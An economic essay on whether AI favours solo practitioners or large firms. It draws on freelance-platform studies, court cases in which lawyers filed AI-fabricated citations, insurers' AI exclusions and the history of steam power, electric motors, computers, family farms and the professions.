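Customers can learn something from a practitioner's reputation because the practitioner could lose it. Suppose an engineer can save $2,000 by skipping a soil test, with a 5% chance that clients find out. Leaving lawsuits aside, skipping the test pays only if discovery would cost the engineer less than $40,000 in future profit. An established practitioner probably has more than that at stake, but a newcomer may not, and neither may someone who plans to retire next year. A firm of fifty engineers has much more to lose from one bad job, and it expects to stay in business after any of them retires. It still has to check their work, because an employee who skips the test mostly risks the firm's future profits.

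Firms also offer continuity. If a lone engineer breaks a leg halfway through a project, the client has to wait or brief someone new, whereas a firm can assign another of its engineers. An independent can arrange for another practitioner to step in, buy insurance against claims and guarantee the work, though a guarantee is worth little if the business may close long before it expires.

Ratings on online platforms partly substitute for a firm's name. A stranger with two hundred good reviews seems a safer choice than one with none. Ratings do little for newcomers, and Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, point out that the intense competition on freelance platforms is particularly hard on people who lack a reputation. Customers can also rate only what they notice, such as whether an electrician arrived on time, and not whether a connection will overheat in five years.

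AI might help match buyers with freelancers. The freelance marketplace Fiverr has launched Mira, an AI tool that turns a buyer's brief into a project plan and suggests a freelancer. According to *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Edgeman, 2026), first-time buyers matched by Mira cancel about a quarter less often, and their median order is five times as large. But buyers with big, serious projects may be more likely to use Mira, so the figures don't establish that it makes strangers more trustworthy.

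### Invented citations in court

Law offers some evidence on whether customers should worry about a person working alone with AI, because courts publish the mistakes. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court cases involving citations, quotations and other material that AI made up. For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn selected 114 American cases from the database, dated June 2023 to October 2025, in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that AI had caused or probably caused. She then looked up the size of each lawyer's practice.

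About 90% of the practices were solo or had no more than 25 lawyers. This is less damning than it sounds, because many lawyers work in such practices to begin with. Pfefferkorn calls the profession "dominated by small and solo practices" but gives no figures. The last column of the table uses the American Bar Foundation's count of lawyers in private practice for 2005, which separates small firms from larger ones at 20 lawyers instead of 25.

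| Size of practice | Practices in the cases | Share of cases' practices | Share of private-practice lawyers, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 65 | 50% | 49% |
| Small firm | 51 | 40% | about 26% |
| Larger firm | 11 | 9% | about 26% |
| Government | 2 | 2% | – |

Solo lawyers turn up about as often as their numbers would predict, small firms more often, and larger firms much less often. So having a few colleagues doesn't seem to have prevented these errors, though a large firm's review procedures may have.

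The comparison is rough because the count of lawyers is two decades old, many lawyers at large firms never file anything in court, and Pfefferkorn sometimes had to guess whether a lawyer was solo. The cases also include only errors that somebody caught. Large firms make such errors too. AEI, an American policy institute, reports that Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's most prestigious firms, apologised to a federal judge for a filing full of AI errors.

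The number of cases is growing quickly. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts the American decisions in Charlotin's database that involve a lawyer: 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to early October. Lawyers use AI more than they did and judges now look for these mistakes, so the error rate per filing could be falling even as the count rises.

The penalties can be heavy for a small business. Fortune (2026) reported that a federal judge in Oregon had imposed $110,000 in sanctions on two lawyers for 23 fabricated citations and eight invented quotations. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a case in which a federal court in Alabama suspended a lawyer from practising in its district for three months and disqualified both the lawyer and the firm from the case. Colleagues could have kept that lawyer's other cases going, whereas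 a solo lawyer's clients in that court would have had to find someone else.

Software could prevent many of these errors. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, counted more than 1,000 filings with invented citations and considered automatic checks as a remedy. A program can look up whether a cited case exists, but verifying that a real case supports the argument is harder.

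### Insurance for work done with AI

A practitioner's insurance reassures customers only if it covers the way the practitioner works. Some insurers have started to exclude AI. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for professional liability and other policies that removes cover for claims arising from any use of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Verisk's exclusions apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover injuries and property damage rather than bad professional advice.

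An insurer doesn't have to adopt either exclusion. A policy that doesn't mention AI may well cover an AI model's mistake that the practitioner failed to catch, since the practitioner is responsible for the work either way. But lawyers' policies often exclude fines and sanctions, so the lawyers in Oregon might have had to pay theirs themselves. Exclusions affect firms too, but a large firm can negotiate the wording of its policy or pay a claim from its own funds, while an independent usually has to take a standard policy.

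### Customers who do the work themselves

A customer who trusts AI may not need the practitioner. Pfefferkorn's download from the database also contained 160 American cases in which people without a lawyer had submitted the AI errors, more than the 114 involving lawyers. Many of these people probably couldn't have afforded a lawyer, so they aren't all lost customers. Their use of AI also creates work for opposing lawyers, some of it at large firms. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* predicts that law firm partners will warn clients of a long fight whenever a plaintiff has no lawyer.

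Freelance platforms provide better data on lost customers, because a client who wants a short text or a logo can easily try an AI tool first. Two early studies compared freelance work that AI tools could do with work they could not, before and after the tools appeared. For example, if writing jobs fell by 5% and data-entry jobs by 3%, the estimated effect of AI would be a drop of two percentage points.

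Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. Demirci and colleagues instead counted job posts on another leading platform. They started with 1,386,642 posts from July 2021 to July 2023 and used an algorithm to group them by the skills employers asked for.

| Study | Kind of work | Measure | Change relative to less affected work |
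|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Writing and editing | Jobs per freelancer | –2% |
| Hui and colleagues | Writing and editing | Earnings per freelancer | –5.2% |
| Hui and colleagues | Design, images and art | Earnings per freelancer | –5.2% |
| Demirci and colleagues | Writing | Job posts | –30% |
| Demirci and colleagues | Software, apps and websites | Job posts | –21% |
| Demirci and colleagues | Engineering | Job posts | –10% |
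| Demirci and colleagues | Graphic design | Job posts | –18% |

The engineering posts were mostly for electrical tasks that involved programming, so we can learn little from them about engineers who sign off drawings for buildings. Demirci and colleagues also found that the number of posts fell further in kinds of work where more people had searched Google for ChatGPT, which supports the view that ChatGPT caused the fall.

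The two studies found effects of very different sizes. One reason may be that Hui and colleagues included only freelancers with an active profile in April 2023, so they missed anyone who had already given up and closed their account. Another possible reason is that many job posts never lead to a hire, and clients may have stopped posting the jobs they cared least about. The average freelancer in the Upwork data earned only about $200 a month there, so a 5.2% fall was roughly $10.

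Upwork freelancers with the best records were not protected and, if anything, lost more than the others. In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, the same researchers suggest that less experienced people could now produce work close to the quality of the best, so clients saw less reason to pay extra for a reputation. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* reports an additional loss of 1.7% of monthly income for each 1% more a freelancer had earned in the past. That rate can't hold over a wide range, because a freelancer who had earned 60% more than another would lose everything, so I would trust the direction of this result more than its size.

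*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises research by Teutloff and colleagues, who found that demand fell for writing and translation, especially for short jobs. In work that AI makes more valuable, such as machine learning, they found that demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices.

Existing freelancers can lose work even when the total on a platform doesn't fall. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study of 312,143 freelancers in which total earnings and contracts held steady after ChatGPT appeared. New freelancers joined in large numbers, while existing ones submitted between 51% and 62% fewer bids. Competition from newcomers with AI can harm established freelancers as much as clients' own use of AI does.

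### Companies that replace freelancers with AI

Those early studies measured the effect of the first ChatGPT and the first good image generators. The newer evidence looks worse for freelancers. Ramp, an American company that processes businesses' card payments and bills, can see how much its customers spend on freelance marketplaces and AI. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, followed businesses that had used these marketplaces in the first half of 2022, and Moretti (2026), in *What the jobs report won't show*, reported his updated figures.

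| Share of the businesses' spending | Late 2021 | Third quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance marketplaces | 0.66% | 0.14% | 0.10% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0% | 2.85% | 5.98% |

By early 2026, 58.5% of the businesses had stopped using the marketplaces. Some would have stopped anyway, and the sample includes only businesses that bought freelance work in 2022, so it leaves out any that started later. The share the businesses now spend on AI is about nine times the highest share they ever spent on these freelancers, so most of the AI spending must be for something other than replacing them.

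To get closer to cause and effect, Stevens compared businesses that had relied heavily on freelancers with those that had barely used them. For every dollar cut from freelance marketplaces, AI spending rose by only 3 cents in the most dependent group, compared with 30 cents in the next group. The most dependent businesses had spent unusually large amounts on freelancers in late 2021, before ChatGPT, so part of the later fall in that spending may have been a return to normal.

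The 3 cents also leaves out the wages of whoever at the business writes the prompts and checks the results, which Stevens couldn't observe. If an employee now produces the brochure that a freelancer used to design, the work has moved from an independent to a firm, the reverse of displacement as defined here.

The marketplaces' own accounts are consistent with this. Fiverr had 2.4 million active buyers in the third quarter of 2026, 25.8% fewer than a year earlier, though the average buyer spent 12.9% more. Together these figures imply that total spending fell by about 16%. Edgeman reports that Fiverr blamed the loss of buyers on a decline in small, cheap jobs and on changes in online search that bring it fewer visitors. Upwork's managers gave the same two reasons for losing clients, according to StockStory's *5 Insightful Analyst Questions From Upwork's Q2 Earnings Call* (2026). AI is involved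 in both, but customers who no longer find the website haven't necessarily replaced freelancers with AI.

Larger jobs have held up better. Upwork (2026) said clients bought $914 million of work in the third quarter, and spending per client rose 8% in a year, to $5,418. Work by freelancers with AI skills grew 55%, to $112 million, or about 12% of the total. AI agents can also search Upwork for a freelancer and draft a job post, which could make it easier for a client to buy a few hours of help from a stranger.

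Electricians and most engineers face less of this threat than the freelancers do. A householder can ask AI why the boiler has stopped, but someone still has to replace the valve. A freelance job is usually short, the client can describe it in writing, and the result arrives as a file, so it is easy to give to either an independent or an AI model.

### Who keeps the gain from faster work

Even practitioners who keep their customers may not keep the money that AI saves. Suppose an engineer takes ten hours to write a report and charges $1,000, or $100 an hour. AI cuts the time to five hours, but competition from others with the same tools can push the price down to $500, which passes the saving to clients. Engineers who use AI then earn $100 an hour again, while anyone who still takes ten hours earns $50 an hour. Engineers therefore have to adopt the tools even if they end up no better off.

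Hasan (2026), in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, calls this pattern the adoption bind. He interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, and thirteen of those also said it was replacing freelance work. One said his circle had an unwritten rule that nobody would design a logo for less than $5, but designers now charged between $1 and $3. He blamed inexperienced competitors and design templates as well as AI. Another said clients offered her less and told her, "I can do this with AI, too." A client can say this without trying it, so a freelancer's price may fall before AI can do the job well.

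Only three of the 30 interviewees directly described pressure on prices, and none said that using AI had lowered their own prices. Most were students, who may have less power to refuse a low offer than an engineer with twenty years of clients. The interviews illustrate how the gain might pass to customers, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does.

The average price of jobs rises when cheap jobs disappear, even if the price of each kind of job stays the same or falls. A higher average therefore doesn't show that customers are paying more for the same work. This caution applies to Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), who found in the published version of their study that the remaining jobs in writing, software and engineering were more complex and offered higher pay. It also applies to the higher spending per client at Fiverr and Upwork.

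Practitioners can keep part of the gain if something limits how many people can do the job, such as a scarce skill that AI doesn't make common. One of Hasan's participants, a web developer, said that clients often built 60 to 70% of a program with AI and then got stuck, and that finishing it took a fairly senior developer. That developer can charge well. The experienced writers on Upwork also had a scarce skill, until anyone could get a version of it from ChatGPT.

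Working locally also narrows the competition. A designer in Dhaka competes with designers everywhere, whereas an electrician competes only with others who can drive to the house. If the local electricians are all booked for the next six weeks, none of them needs to cut prices when AI speeds up their paperwork. Over time, though, they can use the saved hours to take on more jobs, and prices may then start to fall.

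A licence keeps out unqualified competitors, but licensed practitioners can still undercut one another. It also may not stop customers from doing the work themselves, as the people who sued without lawyers show. The platform studies offer little evidence on licensed work. Demirci and colleagues left legal and accounting jobs out of their main analysis because some of those jobs require credentials.

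Reputation can support a higher price where a mistake would be expensive. A client who has trusted an engineer for ten years may pay $600 for the report when a stranger charges $500, since a bad report could cost far more than the extra $100. At five hours per report, the engineer earns $120 an hour instead of $100. An established firm can earn the same premium, so reputation helps independents who already have loyal clients more than those who leave a firm with none.

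Lower prices can also help practitioners by increasing demand. A small builder who wouldn't pay $1,000 for a report might pay $500. The table shows the effect of halving both the price and the time per report, starting from 100 reports a year.

| Reports ordered at $500 | Hours of work (before: 1,000) | Total spending (before: $100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | $50,000 |
| 150 | 750 | $75,000 |
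| 200 | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| 300 | 1,500 | $150,000 |

Orders have to double to keep the same number of engineers busy. If orders rise by 50%, engineers have 25% less work, even though clients get more reports. If orders triple, there is enough work for 50% more engineers at the old hourly pay.

AI seems to reduce freelance work in some fields and increase it in others. Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, found that after ChatGPT's launch, freelancers' work and earnings fell in translation but rose in web development. Perhaps people need only so much translated, while many small businesses would like a better website if they could afford one. The web development result seems to conflict with the 21% fall in software and web job posts that Demirci and colleagues found. But one study measured work and earnings while the other counted posts, and clients may have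 posted fewer jobs but bought more work in each.

Extra demand may not go to independents. Firms can cut their prices too, and a builder buying their first report has no trusted engineer to call and may well choose a firm they've heard of.

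## How machines, electricity and computers changed the size of firms

Small producers struggled to win customers from well-known firms long before AI, and people already hoped that cheap tools would make up for this disadvantage. Steam engines, electric motors and computers all reduced costs that had held small producers back, but large firms could use them too and often gained more. Farming is the main exception, since it mechanised as heavily as manufacturing but stayed largely in family hands.

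### From the workshop to the factory

Most American manufacturing businesses in the early nineteenth century were artisan shops. *Steam power, establishment size, and labor productivity growth* (Atack, Bateman and Margo, 2007) describes the typical shop as an owner and perhaps an assistant or two, who made the whole product with a few hand tools. In Britain, many people worked at home for merchants, who supplied the raw material and collected the finished goods. Factories then took over much of this production in both countries, and scholars still disagree about why.

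In *What Do Bosses Do?*, the economist Marglin (1974) argued that factories gave owners control over workers. Cottage workers chose when and how hard to work, and some of them kept part of the merchant's material. Factory overseers could enforce regular hours and prevent theft. Marglin thought this raised the owner's profit even when the factory used the same equipment as the cottages, as it sometimes did in hand-loom weaving. He also thought masters split the work into small tasks so that no worker knew enough to do without a master. In *Knowledge and Power*, Marglin (1984) argued again that the detailed division of labour owed more to the control it gave capitalists than to efficiency gains that everyone shared.

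The historian David Landes replied in *What Do Bosses Really Do?* (1986) that factories cut costs. He accepted that owners wanted control, but argued that this alone could not have made factories succeed, because cottage production was so cheap. Factories could beat it only once they had machines driven by water or steam.

If Landes is right, workers who can afford equally good machines of their own should be able to compete with the factory. Marglin's account implies that they may still end up working for whoever controls the materials, the credit or the customers.

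In *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up*, Berg (1988) found both accounts too simple. One of her examples is the water frame, a spinning machine that Richard Arkwright patented in 1769. The original was small and had a handle, so a family could have used it at home. But Arkwright's partnership licensed it only in units of a thousand spindles, which made economic sense only in a water-powered mill. A historian whom Berg quotes suspects that Arkwright feared people would copy the machine in their cottages. The machine did cut costs, as Landes said, but if the historian is right, its owners chose the scale to keep control of it. The spinning jenny, a rival machine, spread first in cottages, in versions with 12 to 16 spindles. Berg also cites places such as Birmingham and Sheffield, where small workshops went on inventing and adopting new techniques long after factories appeared.

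American census data let us test part of the dispute. Atack, Bateman and Margo call any establishment with at least 16 workers a factory.

| | 1850 | 1880 |
|---|---|---|
| Establishments that used steam | 6.8% | 20.5% |
| Manufacturing workers who worked in factories | 61.5% | 77.4% |
| Factory workers whose factory used steam | 22.8% | 63.2% |
| Other workers whose workplace used steam | 9.5% | 25.5% |

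In 1850, most manufacturing workers already worked in factories, and nearly half of those factory workers had neither steam nor water power. Large workplaces could evidently exist without powered machines. This counts against Landes's explanation, but it doesn't prove Marglin right, because a large workshop can also save labour by dividing up hand work.

Steam and factories then grew together. Atack and colleagues estimate that the spread of steam can account for about half the growth in factory employment between 1850 and 1880, though they think this is probably too high because other causes also contributed. They found that steam was worth more to large establishments. Small shops with steam produced about 27% more value per worker than small shops without power, while factories with steam produced about 53% more than factories without it. Much of this difference came from having more equipment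 of every kind. After allowing for that, the advantage was about 20% for factories and too small to distinguish from zero for small shops.

### The shoemaker and the shoe factory

In the 1890s, the U.S. Department of Labor sent agents to compare hand and machine production of hundreds of specific goods, task by task. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019) digitised the results in *“Automation” of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*. One entry compares a shoemaker with a factory, each making 100 pairs of medium-grade men's laced shoes.

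The shoemaker traced each customer's feet and carved a last, the wooden form a shoe is built on. Carving took 54 minutes a pair, or about 91 hours for the whole batch. The factory bought standard lasts from a specialist supplier and used them for thousands of pairs. So part of the saving came from changing the product from custom-made shoes to standard sizes.

The shoemaker's work consisted of 72 tasks, while the factory's consisted of 173, 80 of which used steam power. For example, shoemakers had trimmed surplus leather with a sharp knife, which required a steady hand. Factory workers held the shoe against a powered blade, which was much faster but could ruin the shoe in a moment.

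Across all the manufactured goods in the study, machine production took on average about a seventh of the time that hand production did. Ploughs were an extreme case. Two men in an artisan shop needed 118 hours of labour to make one, and a factory with 52 workers needed less than four.

Atack, Margo and Rhode (2022), in *Mechanization Takes Command?*, attribute only about a quarter to a third of the productivity gain to powered machinery. If that share applies to the gain in logarithms, which is how their earlier paper measured it, an artisan who bought powered tools and changed nothing else would have worked 1.6 to 1.9 times as fast as one working by hand, while the factory worked seven times as fast. Much of the rest of the gain probably came from dividing the work more finely. The typical hand worker in the study did two of the listed tasks, while the typical factory worker did only one.

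The finer division of labor created work for managers. A third of the factory tasks had no equivalent in the hand shops, and about a fifth of these new tasks were supervising workers or inspecting, finishing and packing the goods. A shoemaker who made the whole shoe was responsible for the result, but no production worker in the factory was, so someone else had to check it.

The study is limited as evidence about firms because the agents didn't choose the businesses at random and recorded time and wages but not the cost of the machines. The sevenfold saving in time therefore can't be read as a sevenfold saving in cost. But the time saved was so large that few independent shoemakers could have matched the factory's price by working harder.

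Village blacksmiths faced the same competition from factories that made ploughs, rakes and hoes. According to Atack and colleagues, some closed and others switched from making things to repairing them. By the end of the century, so few smiths still made things that the manufacturing census stopped listing them separately. Repair suited a person working alone because each broken tool was different and its owner lived nearby. Much of a modern plumber's or electrician's work is also varied and local.

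### Electric motors and the small workshop

Until late in the nineteenth century, a factory usually had one steam engine or water wheel, which turned long iron shafts along the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was in use. This system made little sense for a small shop, because small steam engines wasted much more energy than large ones.

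*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) recounts that an engineer had concluded by 1891 that electricity was usually cheaper than steam for anyone who needed only a little power. A workshop could buy a small motor, draw current from a central power station and pay for power only while the machine ran.

Several writers expected small workshops to revive as a result. The Russian anarchist Kropotkin, in *Small Industries and Industrial Villages (Continued)*, first published in 1898 and later revised, saw no reason why villages shouldn't have their own small motors and factories. He argued that electric power from a central station removed the advantage of a big engine. The American critic Lewis Mumford agreed and, in a passage quoted by the anarchist think tank C4SS, praised Kropotkin for understanding how flexible electric power was. P2P Foundation's *The Homebrew Industrial Revolution, Chapter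 One*, a more recent work in the same tradition, argues that the main reason for having factories disappeared once each machine could have its own motor.

Ralph Borsodi, an American writer of the 1920s and 1930s, went further and expected production to return to the home. He noticed that a factory's distribution costs rise as it grows, because it has to sell to people further away. Suppose a factory can make a jar of tomatoes for 20 cents but spends another 20 on shipping, advertising and the shopkeeper's margin. A household that makes the same jar for 30 cents saves 10 cents, even though the factory makes it for less. The argument works for people who produce for their own use, but a solo producer who sells to strangers has to pay for distribution too.

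Factories adopted electric motors in three stages over several decades. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts. Then they gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Finally, they put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts. The first factory motor probably began running in 1883, but electricity still provided less than 5% of the power for driving machinery in 1899, about 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929.

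Owners had bought motors to save coal, but they gained more from changing the layout of the factory. With the shafts gone, they could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of in rows, and overhead cranes could carry materials anywhere in the building. The U.S. Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area. In reports that an engineering professor collected in 1901, output often rose by 20% to 30% with the same machines and number of workers. A workshop with two machines has little to rearrange, so it would have gained much less.

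The average U.S. factory grew from 23 wage earners in 1899 to 31 in 1919. The Census of Manufactures counted about 207,500 establishments with 4.7 million wage earners in the first year, and about 290,000 with 9.1 million in the second. Electric motors weren't the only cause of this growth. The census left out hand trades, so it could have missed some growth among the smallest workshops, but it shows no sign that production was moving out of factories. Devine adds that engineering journals began to describe very large factory buildings as electric drive spread, perhaps because owners no longer had to worry that one broken shaft would stop the whole plant.

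The forecasters were right that motors helped small shops, but they mistakenly thought power was the main thing holding those shops back. Devine estimates that driving the machinery accounted for about a twentieth of production costs, so a small shop that paid twice as much for this as a factory did would have total costs only about 5% higher. A motor could remove that handicap, but it didn't give a small shop the finer division of labour that had made the shoe factory so fast.

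Kropotkin argued that small trades usually failed because they couldn't organise the sale of their goods, rather than because they lacked mechanical power. His best example was the cutlers of Sheffield, who rented tiny workshops in buildings where a central engine supplied the power. They already had what electric motors were expected to bring to small trades. Kropotkin thought that a company which put them all into one factory might not make knives more cheaply, but would still earn more because it could buy iron and coal for less and deal directly with large buyers. He proposed that the cutlers buy and sell through a cooperative.

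This is the premise about customers again. It fits the cutlers better than the shoemakers, whose factory rivals were far faster as well as better at selling. Kropotkin accepted that hand looms had no future in plain cloth, but he expected small producers to last where taste, skill or frequent new designs mattered. This was a reasonable view at the time. According to figures he cites, about 165,000 of some 850,000 industrial workers in Belgium, one of the most industrial countries in Europe, were artisans working alone or with their families.

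Mumford came to think that old institutions had taken over the new technology. C4SS's *A Wrong Turn* quotes his complaint about "paleotechnic purposes with neotechnic means", meaning that companies and governments were using electricity to prolong the age of coal and steam. His argument resembles Marglin's view of the factory and may explain some decisions, but rearranging machines also raised output, so owners had a good reason to keep their factories even if they didn't care about control.

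### Computers and the internet

Computers made it cheaper to keep records, compare suppliers and send instructions. Under Coase's theory, this could make firms larger or smaller, and the early evidence pointed to smaller ones. *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (1994), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Thomas Malone, Vijay Gurbaxani and Ajit Kambil, compared American industries and found that the average firm later became smaller in those that invested more in information technology. The effect was greatest two to three years after the investment.

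Malone and Robert Laubacher turned this idea into a forecast in *The Dawn of the E-Lance Economy* (1998). They argued that railways, telephones and mainframe computers had favoured big companies by making it cheaper to coordinate from the centre. They predicted that personal computers and electronic networks would favour individuals, who could now coordinate with one another, and that the individual would replace the corporation as the basic unit of the economy. Freelancers would form a team for each project and disperse afterwards, much as film crews do.

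The online marketplaces for freelancers did appear, but they have stayed small. At the latest quarterly rate, clients buy about $3.7 billion of work a year through Upwork, while Accenture, a single consulting company, takes in around $70 billion. The comparison understates how much freelancers do, because they also find work in other ways, but they haven't replaced the corporation as the basic unit of the economy.

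Large companies have become more dominant. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2024), Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann used American tax statistics to show that the top 1% of corporations held about 70% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 97% in the 2010s. Before the 1970s, concentration rose most in manufacturing and mining, and afterwards in services, retail and wholesale. It rose more in industries that invested more in research and information technology.

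Concentration began to rise decades before businesses had computers, so these findings don't prove that computers caused it. Assets are also a poor measure of skilled work, since a consultancy owns little besides its computers and furniture. The figures leave out sole proprietors, so they don't show what share of the work independent practitioners have gained or lost.

The 1994 and 2024 results look contradictory, but they measure different things. Suppose an industry with 1,000 employees changes as follows.

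| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 10 with 100 employees each | 1 with 500 employees |
| Small firms | None | 50 with 10 employees each |
| Average employees per firm | 100 | About 20 |
| Largest firm's share of employees | 10% | 50% |

The average firm is now a fifth of its former size, and one company employs half the industry. Technology could easily cause both changes by making small businesses easier to start and huge ones easier to run. So a falling average firm size, like a rising number of solo businesses, doesn't show that large firms are becoming less dominant.

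In *The Industrial Revolution in Services*, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg studied industries that, like plumbing and dentistry, have to serve customers locally. They found that national concentration in American services, retail and wholesale rose between 1977 and 2013 because firms spread to more places. Workplaces didn't get bigger, and many got smaller. They think the cause was a new kind of technology that is expensive to develop but lowers costs wherever a firm uses it. A restaurant chain, for instance, can pay once for software that predicts how many cooks and how much food each branch needs, then use it in every branch.

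Suppose such software costs $2 million to develop and saves each site $20,000 a year. A chain with 200 sites recovers the cost in six months, while the owner of one restaurant would need a hundred years. The chain loses this advantage if a supplier rents equally good software to everyone. This is the main hope that AI offers independents, but it depends on the software working well without data from hundreds of sites.

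This kind of growth also had a limit. Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg found that the largest American firms' share of all employment stayed roughly stable because the top firms had become more specialised, gaining ground in some industries and withdrawing from others.

Brynjolfsson helped produce the 1994 evidence linking computers to smaller firms, but he and Hitzig now predict that AI will make firms larger on average, make industries more concentrated and give local managers less freedom. They judge the early evidence largely consistent with this prediction. Their prediction concerns a technology far more capable than ordinary computers, so the record on those computers gives it only limited support.

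### Why farms stayed in the family

American farmers replaced horses with tractors and hand harvesting with combines, yet families still own and run well over 90% of the country's farms and produce most of its food. In the 1870s and 1880s, some companies tried to run enormous wheat farms like factories in the Red River Valley of present-day North Dakota and Minnesota, with professional managers, hired crews and the latest machinery. Most of these farms broke up within a few decades.

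The economists Douglas Allen and Dean Lueck argued in *The Nature of the Farm* (1998) that a big farm gains less than a big factory from dividing work among specialists, because farm work is seasonal. A shoe factory can employ someone to trim leather all year. If a wheat farm needs three weeks of planting and three weeks of harvesting, a specialist planter has nothing to do for the other 49 weeks. Farm workers therefore have to do many different jobs.

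The other half of the explanation is that farm work is hard to monitor. A careless worker can plant seed too deep or notice a disease too late, but the weather affects the crop so much that the owner can't easily tell afterwards whether it or the worker was to blame. Farmers who own the crop bear the loss themselves, so they have a reason to take care. If specialisation brings little benefit and supervision is difficult, a family can produce more cheaply than a company with hired hands. Allen and Lueck found support for this in data on more than a thousand farms in British Columbia and Louisiana.

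The same reasoning explains why some farming moved into large companies. Chickens live indoors, where the weather hardly matters, and farmers can raise several flocks a year in one barn. Workers can repeat the same task all year, and a company can compare one barn's results with another's. In the United States, the farmer often still owns the barn, while a company owns the birds, supplies the feed and sets many of the rules. These farmers look independent in the statistics, but they have given up much of their control over the work.

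Family farms also avoided owning every machine they needed. Crews with combine harvesters travel north across the Great Plains as the wheat ripens and cut each farm's crop for a fee. Each combine is in use for months, although each farm needs it for only a few days. The arrangement is like renting time on a joinery machine, but the crew has to arrive before the rain.

Companies didn't displace family farms, but most farm families still had to find other work. The United States had about 6.8 million farms in 1935 and 1.9 million in 2022. Machines let each family work far more land, and demand for food didn't grow nearly fast enough to keep all of them busy. If AI lets one engineer do the work of three, independent engineers could likewise keep their share of the market while two out of three of them leave it.

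Building trades resemble farming in that jobs are scattered and varied, and poor work, such as a bad electrical connection, may stay hidden for years. But the seasons matter much less, and a company with enough customers can keep a heat pump specialist busy all year. Monitoring can also become easier, as it did in trucking, where on-board computers made drivers less likely to own their trucks.

### How far the history applies to AI

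In the hypothetical engineering firm, support staff and management made up 28% of the price. The real share varies, but AI can affect more of the cost of office work than the motor could in a workshop, where driving the machinery made up about 5% of the cost. AI therefore has a better chance than electricity had of reviving solo production. For an electrician who spends most of the day in other people's houses, the share AI can affect is smaller and closer to the motor's.

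A more basic difference is in the division of labour. Steam divided the shoemaker's job into 173 tasks, and the factory needed people to do them. An AI agent can carry out many steps in a row, so one person may be able to direct work that used to require a department. Atack and colleagues also think AI and robotics have quite different implications for the division of labour. Nineteenth-century workers could safely specialise in one or two tasks, but today varied skills may be better insurance against automation. They also suggest AI could make it cheaper to rearrange tasks as conditions change.

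This is the best reason to doubt that AI will repeat the history of steam. It applies more clearly to the size of firms than to who owns them. A company could use agents to shrink its staff from fifty to five and keep all its customers. People working alone could then have the same problem as Kropotkin's cutlers, who could make a good knife without a factory but had trouble selling it.

The terms on which a technology is available also matter. Arkwright's partnership licensed its spinning machine, the water frame, in units too large for a cottage. AI companies, by contrast, have so far sold subscriptions that one person can afford. But they could change this, and an independent worker can't copy a rented model at home as cottagers might have copied the water frame.

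Early evidence about a new technology is hard to interpret because firms take time to reorganise around it. Sixteen years after the first factory motor, electricity still drove less than a twentieth of factory machinery, and many owners had only replaced their old engine with an electric one. The big gains came after they redesigned their buildings. The first studies of computers found that firms were shrinking, whereas later ones found the largest firms pulling ahead. AI has spread much faster than motors did, so the delay may be shorter this time. But ChatGPT appeared only four years ago, and many firms are probably still using AI inside an organisation they designed without it. If they reorganise around it later, independents who are ahead today could lose their lead.

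These few famous cases can't give us a probability that AI will favour large firms, but they are more useful for judging particular kinds of work. Factories did best where they could standardise the product and repeat each task all year, as with shoes and chickens. People working for themselves lasted longer where jobs varied and the owner's care mattered but was hard to check, as on wheat farms. By that test, writing a standard report on an ordinary house is more exposed to competition from firms than repairing an old house. The test isn't reliable on its own, because doctors' work is also varied and hard to check, yet solo practice has declined in medicine.

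## What happened to solo practice in medicine, law, dentistry and pharmacy

The last premise of the argument, that the law lets practitioners work alone, has been true of American medicine, dentistry, law and pharmacy for more than a century. Self-employment was once usual in all four professions. It has nearly disappeared in pharmacy and declined in medicine and dentistry, but it seems to have held up better in law. All four professions remained licensed throughout, so permission to practise can't explain these differences.

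### Why practitioners worked alone

Paul Starr's *The Social Transformation of American Medicine* (1982) is the standard history of the American medical profession. A nineteenth-century doctor had little besides knowledge and a bag of instruments, and mostly treated patients in their homes. Travel took so long that a doctor might see only five to seven patients a day. Cars and telephones cut travel time, and by the early 1940s a general practitioner saw about 20 a day. These inventions raised a doctor's output without requiring a company to own them.

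Patients couldn't judge the treatment, so they relied on a doctor they knew. Most states introduced medical licences in the late nineteenth century, which kept out untrained competitors. The other professions were similar. A lawyer needed books and an office, a dentist needed a chair and a drill, and a pharmacist needed a shop and some stock. Pharmacists also knew how to mix medicines to order, which gave customers a reason to return to the same person.

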